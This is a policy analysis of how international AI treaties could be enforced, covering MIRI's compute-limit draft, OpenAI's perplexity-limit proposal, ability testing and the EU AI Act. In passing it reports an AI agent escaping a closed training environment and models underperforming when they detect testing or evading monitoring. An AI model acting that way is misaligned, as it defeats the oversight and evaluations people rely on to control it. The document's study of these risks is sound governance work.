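The Council acted on Iran in 2006 when it had technical findings from a body it trusted, agreement among the permanent members, and a target without a veto. Syria's case shows that findings alone are not enough. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Council over a building in the desert that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that was very likely an undeclared reactor. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Council took no action.

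The technical findings would be the easiest part for an AI agreement to reproduce. Its parties could set up an inspectorate, as several proposals for such a treaty suggest, and let a board report breaches by majority vote. They should also copy the rule that a declaration inspectors cannot verify counts against the state, since otherwise a developer's best strategy would be to refuse them entry. Inspectors might not be able to measure AI development as reliably as they weigh uranium, but that is a separate problem.

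Agreement among the permanent members would be much harder to obtain on frontier AI. The five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons also hold the vetoes, so when they sanctioned Iran they were defending a rule that restricted them little. A strict limit on frontier AI would bind the United States and China. They might well agree to stop other countries from exceeding it, and the approach used against Iran in 2006 could work against a developer in a country without a powerful ally. But the leading developers are American and Chinese, and their home states could veto enforcement against them however the treaty was worded.

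Snapback offers a partial way around the veto, because it records the permanent members' consent in advance. To use it in the Council, the United States and China would have to accept a resolution under which a rival could bring sanctions on them by vetoing a draft. Russia and China accepted that in 2015 for Iran's nuclear programme, but it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing accepting it for its own companies. There were also old sanctions to restore in Iran's case, whereas negotiators of an AI agreement would have to write new penalties.

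The same reversal would be more realistic outside the Council. Suppose a treaty gave its members access to one another's advanced chips and markets, and that this access lapsed thirty days after an adverse report unless two thirds of the members voted to continue it. The accused state's friends would then have to assemble a majority, rather than just block one as they would under an ordinary rule. Iran's case suggests that the trigger should be an inspectorate's finding rather than one government's belief, because a rival could otherwise use the clause to hold back a competitor. It also suggests that the monitors' mandate and budget should continue automatically along with the penalties. The agreement would also need a power to suspend training during the vote, because a developer could finish a large training run within the thirty days.

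## A compute-based AI agreement, tested on a breach

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a treaty to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The draft limits the compute used to train AI, which inspectors could check if they had access to data centres. But if an American or Chinese developer broke the limit with its government's permission, the World Court would take years to rule, and a veto would then stop the Security Council from enforcing the judgment.

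### Two draft treaties

MIRI's draft exists in two versions. One is a research paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would cause human extinction.

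Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 operations. They also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, because developers have published the weights of many of these models and nobody can recall them. These are strict limits. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

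Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need permission. In the paper, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve each run in writing, and the developer may use only training techniques from an official list. In the website version, a new international agency decides, and a run may go ahead if the agency does not reply within thirty days.

The drafts control chips so that the limits can be enforced. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find, gather and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Both drafts also restrict research that would make training more efficient,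 since developers could otherwise train more and more capable AI within the limits.

The two versions differ most in who decides. The paper creates a council of two members, the United States and China, which can act only when both agree. The website version has a council of fifteen, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. It decides by majority vote, so no state has a veto. By its own account, the website version was not written by policymakers or experts in international law.

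*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder "conditional AI safety treaty". Earlier proposals it reviews set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, but it leaves the number to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A developer could train above the threshold as long as the institutes considered the risk acceptable. Otherwise, the home state would have to make the developer pause.

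| | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Ban above 10^24 operations, permission needed above 10^22 | Audits above a threshold that safety institutes set |
| Chips | Register of all clusters above 16 H100s | Reports on chip sales and on cloud customers' use |
| Inspections | Continuous, plus challenge inspections of suspected sites | Routine or challenge inspections, perhaps by an international body |
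| Disputes | The treaty's own council | No procedure |
| Response to a breach | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or force | The home state pauses the training |

Neither proposal relies on the World Court. In the website version of MIRI's proposal, the procedure for disputes ends with the treaty's own council. It mentions the Security Council only as one of several places a state might try before resorting to force. The conditional treaty leaves enforcement to each state, so if a home state refused to stop its developer, the other parties would have no agreed next step. They also could not sue the United States or China at the Court, because neither country accepts its jurisdiction in general and neither proposal contains a clause granting it.

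### What outsiders can check

Compute is easier to monitor than most other inputs to AI, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues estimate how well other states could find clusters of different sizes. The times in this table are based on their assumption that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second in training.

| H100s in the cluster | Could other states find it? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
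|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Hard below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Exempt from registration | 2 years | 200 years |

The sites that outsiders can find most easily could also break the limit fastest. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could serve customers all day, train an illegal model for three hours at night and look the same from a satellite throughout.

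Inspectors need to enter the data centre to find out what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure the site's power use and monitor the traffic between chips, since large training runs usually require the chips to exchange a lot of data. They could also ask the operator to declare its work, then rerun a sample and compare the results. If none of this gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. This resembles the nuclear safeguards rule that it counts against the state if inspectors cannot account for material.

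Chips that securely recorded their own use would make the inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that developing versions that resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years, and knew of no significant progress since. Until such chips exist, the treaty would depend on foreign inspectors working inside the data centres of companies that guard their methods closely.

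Monitoring only the leading developers would also miss most of the hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute. The register would have to include cloud companies and other owners whose chips a developer might rent.

Research is the hardest part to check. A few people with ordinary computers can work on a more efficient training method, and their office would show no sign of it. MIRI's draft relies on interviews with researchers, auditors inside some organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 people, few enough for governments to keep track of. But a government running a secret project could keep its researchers away from the interviewers.

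### An American developer refuses to stop

Suppose the United States and China have joined a treaty with MIRI's limits and an added jurisdiction clause that neither country may opt out of. An American developer with 100,000 H100s starts a training run of 10^26 operations. The run passes the treaty's limit after three hours and needs about twelve more days to finish. Inspectors object, but the developer refuses to stop.

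Inspectors at a registered site would know about the breach almost at once, because the developer never received permission for the run. If the developer used a secret site, another state would have to suspect it and request a challenge inspection. The host government would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. In the paper's version, the United States could block the inspection of a site on its own territory by refusing that approval, but in the website version, eight of the fifteen council members could approve it over American objections.

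The American government could end the breach within days, provided Congress had passed an implementing law that lets it suspend training. This is the only step likely to work before the training run ends. If the company is defying a government that wants to comply, this step should settle the matter.

The harder case is a government that lets the company continue, perhaps because it suspects China of cheating or wants the model for its armed forces. MIRI's draft forbids parties to "permit" anyone in their jurisdiction to exceed the limit, and a government that knows about the run and tolerates it clearly breaks that rule. A government that the developer had deceived could argue that it had not permitted the run. But the draft also obliges parties to "prevent" the development of superintelligence, and a court might read this as requiring success, not just reasonable care.

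China could now complain under the treaty. In the website version, the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, by which time the run would be nearly half finished. The council could then vote to make the United States give up chips, or call for sanctions, but it would depend on governments to carry out either measure. In the paper's version, the United States could block any such decision. Switching off chips remotely, which the paper also mentions, would be the quickest remedy, but the technology is not ready, and the council would again need American consent.

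If China went to the World Court, it would first ask for provisional measures. Ukraine waited eighteen days for its order against Russia, and The Gambia waited ten weeks for its order against Myanmar, so the developer would probably have finished training before the judges ruled. China would do better to ask that the United States secure the weights and prevent their release. Even then, on a literal reading of Article 94(2), the Security Council could not enforce the order.

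A final judgment would take about two years if the United States withdrew from the case early, as it did in the Nicaragua case, and perhaps seven if it contested every stage. China could then ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States would veto any enforcement measure, which would end the legal process. China's veto would protect a Chinese developer in the same way.

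Nearly all the leading AI developers are based in countries with a Security Council veto. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are American, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, is based in France, which also has a veto.

The United States might also leave the treaty. The website version requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. That rule would help if a government left because it had lost interest in the treaty, but one that left to build a more powerful model would have a strong reason to keep its chips.

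### A home state without a veto

Now suppose that the developer and its data centre are in a country such as Canada or South Korea. The technical facts and the length of the run are the same, but the home state has no veto in the Security Council or in either version of MIRI's council. It probably depends on the United States or China for chips, cloud services and trade. If both pressed it to stop the developer, it would have strong reasons to comply within days.

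If it refused, a lawsuit would be no faster than before. But the Security Council could act without a judgment by declaring the training run a threat to the peace and imposing binding sanctions under Chapter VII. It can do this quickly when the permanent members agree. In August 1990, it imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A training run would be a less obvious threat than an invasion, and the Council took months to sanction Iran, but even that is faster than a court case that lasts for years.

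A permanent member could also protect the home state, as China and Russia have protected Myanmar. This is most likely if the developer is useful to that member, for instance because it shares its models or one of the member's companies owns the data centre.

| Stage | Time since training began | Home state with a veto | Home state without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors report an open breach | Hours or days | The home state can still stop the run | The home state can still stop the run |
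| Deadline for an explanation to the treaty's council | About a week | Paper: the United States or China can block action. Website: a majority can act | The council can act |
| Run of 10^26 operations ends | 12 days | The weights exist and somebody could copy them | The weights exist and somebody could copy them |
| Provisional measures | 3 to 10 weeks | Binding, but without enforcement | Binding; the Council can act under Chapter VII |
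| Judgment | 2 to 7 years | Binding | Binding |
| Recourse to the Security Council | After the judgment | Stops at the home state's veto | Stops only if an ally vetoes or too few members vote in favour |

A lawsuit would therefore add little to enforcement in either case, because a home state with a veto could block the Council even after a judgment, and the Council could act against most other states without a judgment. The Court would be more useful if the parties honestly disagreed about the rules, for example about whether several linked runs count as one. A judgment could settle that question for later cases, and a government that had acted in good faith would probably accept it.

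### Withholding chips

If neither the Court nor the Council can act in time, the parties could use their control of chips. Under MIRI's draft, members can normally buy AI chips from one another, while non-members can expect to be refused. This works like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban but could be more effective because so few companies make the goods. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory they use.

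Such a ban would be most effective against a smaller country that buys all its chips abroad. Such a country could not build a frontier data centre, or replace an existing one when the chips wore out after a few years. The draft would still let non-members rent computing in member states, where inspectors could monitor how they used it, but members could withdraw that access too.

Enforcing the ban against the United States would need the support of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all rely heavily on American military protection. The chips in question are also mostly American designs. China has less to lose from a ban, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. It is also building its own supply chain. If the United States lifted those restrictions as part of the treaty, China would have more to lose.

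A refusal to sell new chips would also come too late to stop the run, because the developer could finish it in twelve days with the 100,000 chips it already has. The refusal would punish the breach by making the next model harder to train. That could still deter a company that plans several years ahead, especially if supplies stopped automatically, just as sanctions return automatically under a snapback clause. It would not deter a developer or government that expected a single model to give it a decisive lead.

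### Sabotage and force

MIRI's draft goes further than sanctions. Article XII in the version on If Anyone Builds It allows any party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on the developer, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A party should use them only as a last resort and, except in an emergency, after trying measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government.

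The argument for sabotage depends on how dangerous one thinks the model is. If a superintelligent system could kill everyone, a single successful breach is irreversible, and every other remedy in the scenario is too slow or can be blocked. A credible threat of sabotage might also deter governments from allowing such a project.

The legal basis is weak, however. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some states claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but they would have to broaden that claim considerably to cover a system that nobody has yet built or used. A treaty cannot remove this obstacle, because the Charter prevails over other treaties under Article 103.

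States that joined could perhaps consent in advance to the use of force on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide or war crimes. But the Union's assembly of members must decide to intervene, whereas MIRI's draft lets a single government act and has the council review the action afterwards. The draft would also allow the same action against countries that never joined and so never consented.

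A government acting alone could also be wrong. It might strike because it misread power data, or because it wanted to slow down a rival. The evidence would be weakest where inspectors had no access, which is also where a government would be most tempted to attack.

Escalation is the most serious objection. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, and a treaty promise not to treat it as provocation would probably not hold. In practice, governments would threaten force mainly against weaker countries, the same ones the Security Council could already sanction. Cyber sabotage carries less risk of war, but its effects may be temporary. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

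Force may also come too late or make the problem worse. Once training ends, bombing the data centre will not destroy copies of the weights elsewhere. A strike would give the developer good reason to split its chips among smaller, hidden sites. Inspectors could then know less than before, as happened after the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants.

### How a compute limit ages

Even a limit that everyone obeyed would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations today will take

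C ÷ g^t

operations after t years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of g, about three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models across many tests and put it at about six.

| Years from now | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
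| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained within MIRI's limit of 10^24 after about two years and seven months. At the threefold rate, this would take a little over four years. After three years of sixfold gains, even the 16 H100s that the draft exempts from registration could in principle train it in about eleven months. These figures are averages, and progress may be faster for some abilities than for others. But a court case as long as The Gambia's would last longer than either period, so the limit would no longer prevent the training of such a model by the time the court ruled.

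Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that a limit of 10^26 operations is already out of date. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published data on its training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

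Anthropic has changed its policy advice accordingly. When it supported California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, since a company would normally prefer a rule that hurt its competitors more than itself.

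*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the figures bad news for treaties that rely on checking compute, because smaller and less closely watched clusters may soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models are not all of them, and that the strongest Claude models may still have needed more than 10^26 operations. If so, a limit could still catch the most dangerous systems for a while. Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for one family of Claude models, but lowered the estimate after the disclosure. If a well-informed outsider can overestimate the compute behind a famous model, a treaty cannot rely on such estimates to prove a breach, and inspectors would need the developer's own records.

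The figures are less of a problem for MIRI's limit, which is a hundred times lower. The drafters also made provision for lowering it. In both versions, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the council must approve the change within thirty days. In the paper's version, the United States or China could therefore keep a limit too high by withholding consent. Thresholds would need frequent revision in any case. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to review them as often as every couple of months.

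Lowering the limit also makes it harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters, which are more numerous, harder to find and more likely to belong to universities or ordinary businesses. A low enough limit would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that any government could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

Their answer is the ban on efficiency research, which they regret but consider necessary. If the ban worked, the limit would become outdated only slowly. But inspectors would find this rule the hardest to check, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research. A government could run these systems on chips it had declared for other purposes, leaving inspectors few human researchers to interview.

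Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it. They chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

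## A model-based AI agreement, tested on the same breach

A model-based agreement limits what a finished AI model can do, however little compute went into it. The leaders of OpenAI proposed limits of this kind in November 2026. Such limits would match the danger more closely than a compute threshold and go out of date more slowly, but other states would find it harder to prove that a developer had broken them. The developer's home state could dispute the breach in good faith, which would weaken every later step towards enforcement.

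### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also proposed that a lab should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

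Altman and Brockman argue that labs must follow shared rules, or cautious ones will fall behind. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and they say the pause hurt the company's competitive position. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

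The proposal is addressed to companies. States could turn it into a treaty, but they would first need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure.

### How perplexity works

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, usually a word or part of one, in a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the training rewards good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

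To calculate it, a tester gives the model text that it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. For n fragments, the log-perplexity, or loss, is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and the perplexity is e^L. Suppose a text has four fragments and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gave every fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

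OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The losses in this table come from *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) and from a passage by Pachocki quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). The other columns follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct fragment |
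|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 2 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitoring, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

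The developers may not have long to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

### Kaplan's objections

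Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The measure misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

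| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same problem over a longer period. He writes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, so nearly all the progress between them came from other sources.

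In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models. A cap might therefore only halve the speed of progress. The 52 per cent figure has a wide range of uncertainty, from 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov does not know whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

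Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a developer could adjust its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss got worse but the model did not. Under the formula, if a developer made a model with a loss of 0.69 give one fragment in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its loss would rise to 0.82. The model would then look weaker than those that began to solve open mathematical problems, though it may be just as useful.

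Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think auditors would probably notice a trick this crude if they could read the training code and data. They are less sure what should count as gaming. A developer might have a good technical reason to train on different data or to predict several fragments at a time, and the change might also worsen its score.

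Even honest scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per fragment. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 fragments and the other into 130, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.77. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead. Each lab also currently tests its models on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

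Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan's objection is a prediction, since no lab has yet worked under such a limit, but labs would clearly have an incentive to make this shift. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build still more capable AI despite the cap.

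Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow progress and labs could add to it later. Kaplan would also track how capable the fully trained model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests placing outside auditors inside the labs.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

A treaty could instead limit specific dangerous abilities, which developers already test for. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. The Forum says these assessments usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated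 cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Some developers state in advance which abilities would make them change their plans for a model. A treaty could make such thresholds binding and common to all developers.

These tests are better at proving a breach than at proving compliance. A model that completes a forbidden task under controlled conditions has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't find the right instructions or give it the right tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart work at MIRI, whose draft treaty limits compute for a related reason.

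A test result can understate a model's ability. A developer could train the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, or the model might do worse when it detects that it is being tested. Better tools and further training can also add abilities after the test. Developers could once argue that a model was safe because it failed a difficult test, but hard tests are running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how quickly models now reach top scores.

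Outside testers need more than a customer's access to deal with these problems. They may have to retrain a copy of the model to bring out abilities its developer has suppressed and to see how it behaves without safeguards. The foundation Open Philanthropy warns that outside testers already face significant limits on access.

Some of the most capable models never reach customers. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased model. People outside a company cannot see what such a model does, but it could already be speeding up the development of its successor. A treaty that required tests only before release would not cover this internal use.

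### What changes in the breach scenario

Suppose again that an American developer starts a twelve-day training run and its government lets it continue, but this time the treaty is model-based. Three steps differ from the compute case.

| | Compute limit | Perplexity limit | Limit on dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| When inspectors could detect a breach | Three hours into the run | Probably late in the run | After training and testing |
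| Main evidence | Records of chips and their use | Score on a secret text | Test results and expert opinion |
| Home state's likely defence | It did not permit the run | The score is misleading | The tests are wrong, or the safeguards are sufficient |

Under a perplexity limit, inspectors could test saved copies of the unfinished model and watch its score approach the limit. Loss falls more slowly as pretraining goes on, so the model would probably cross the limit near the end of it. A dangerous ability might appear only weeks later, during reinforcement learning, and testing for it would take more time. The home state could still prevent most of the harm by then making the developer lock the model away, but this government does not want to.

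If China took the case to the World Court, it would normally have to prove its allegation, and the developer would hold the most important evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court allowed Britain to rely more on inference because Albania controlled the waters where the mines lay. The Court also sent naval experts to examine the site, and it could likewise appoint experts to test a model. But if the United States refused to hand the model over, the judges might infer that it was hiding something and still not know whether the model exceeded the limit. The treaty should therefore require developers to preserve a copy of each model for testing, and treat a refusal of access as a breach in itself.

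Defining the breach would cause the most trouble. Under OpenAI's second principle, a lab may pass a limit once it has shown "sufficient safeguards". The United States and China could sincerely disagree, with the United States producing a long safety report and China calling it inadequate.

The Court has applied a standard like this before. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan relied on this to kill about 3,600 minke whales in the Antarctic. Australia sued in 2010, and in 2014 the Court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four, after examining whether the programme's design and catch were reasonable for its stated scientific aims. Japan ended the programme, missed one season and then started a new programme with a lower quota, which it said met the Court's standard. An American developer could respond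 to a judgment in the same way, by adding a safeguard and declaring that its safeguards were now sufficient.

Such a dispute would make each later stage of enforcement harder. Inspectors could report only a professional opinion, and governments friendly to the United States would have a respectable reason to vote against it. The judges would need longer to hear rival experts. Members of the Security Council would face the same difficulty as the Thai ambassador in 1986, because they would have to decide a technical question before they could find a breach. States considering countermeasures would also hesitate, since retaliating against a breach that never happened is itself illegal. In the formula for compliance, a vague rule lowers p, the probability that others respond, and so makes a breach more attractive.

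A perplexity limit would avoid some of this, because the parties could specify one number, one test set and one method of calculation. But perplexity only partly tracks the danger.

### Combining compute and ability

The main argument for model-based limits is that people fear what a model can do, not how much compute was used to train it. A dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach an outdated threshold would still fail the same ability test. A model-based rule would also not restrict a large model with no dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

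Model-based limits still need updating. Ivanov's result suggests that a fixed perplexity limit would allow more capable models every year. Testers would also have to replace ability tests when models reached top scores or had been trained on the questions.

Such limits would not stop research either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's concern that labs held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the unused methods, could then advance very quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute partly for this reason. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining methods, though inspectors would struggle to check compliance.

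An agreement could combine the two approaches by using a model's training compute to decide whether inspectors must test it, and its abilities to decide whether the developer may use it. A training run above the compute threshold would be legal if the developer announced it, admitted inspectors and did not use the model until it passed. Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar conditional treaty. The parties could lower this threshold more easily than MIRI's limit, because developers of smaller models would face tests instead of a ban.

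The combination would also give a court simpler questions, because judges can decide whether a developer announced a training run far more easily than whether its model is too capable. In 2010 the Court ruled on Argentina's complaint about pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. It found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and consult Argentina, but by eleven to three that it had not broken its duties to protect the river. The case also shows the weakness of relying on procedure, because the Court considered its finding of a procedural breach a sufficient remedy, and the mill that was already running stayed open. An AI treaty would have to ban the use of untested models so that a procedural breach had a practical consequence.

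A waiting period would be similarly easy to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, labs wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Inspectors could verify the dates from the developer's records, though the parties would still have to agree on which models advance the frontier.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

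*Treaty-Following AI* (2025), by the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, proposes that states agree to deploy AI agents designed to refuse any action that would break a particular treaty, even if their own government ordered it. If such agents did much of a developer's programming and research, they could refuse to prepare or carry out a forbidden training run. Their refusal would come before the breach and would not depend on a judgment or a Council vote.

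But the developer would control the agents. It could retrain them to stop refusing, or use an older model that doesn't refuse. Other states could rule this out only with the kind of access that testers already lack. The developer could also divide the work so that no single agent saw enough to recognise a violation, or give the last steps to human engineers.

The method also depends on reliable AI. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's training environment shows that developers cannot yet count on their systems to stay within much simpler bounds. A vague treaty would make this problem worse, because an agent would have to judge whether safeguards were "sufficient", and its developer could train it to accept a convenient answer. Agents could apply a clear rule more consistently, such as refusing to start any run that lacks an inspector's digital approval. Such a safeguard could stop careless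 violations and slow deliberate ones, but a government determined to break the treaty could order the developer to remove it.

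## The EU AI Act: enforcement through market access

The European Union can penalise an American AI developer without US consent, a World Court judgment or a Security Council vote. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to examine advanced models, keep them off the European market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. This power works best on a developer that wants to sell in Europe and is much weaker against one that leaves the EU or keeps its best model for itself.

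### Models and duties under the Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. Their developers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

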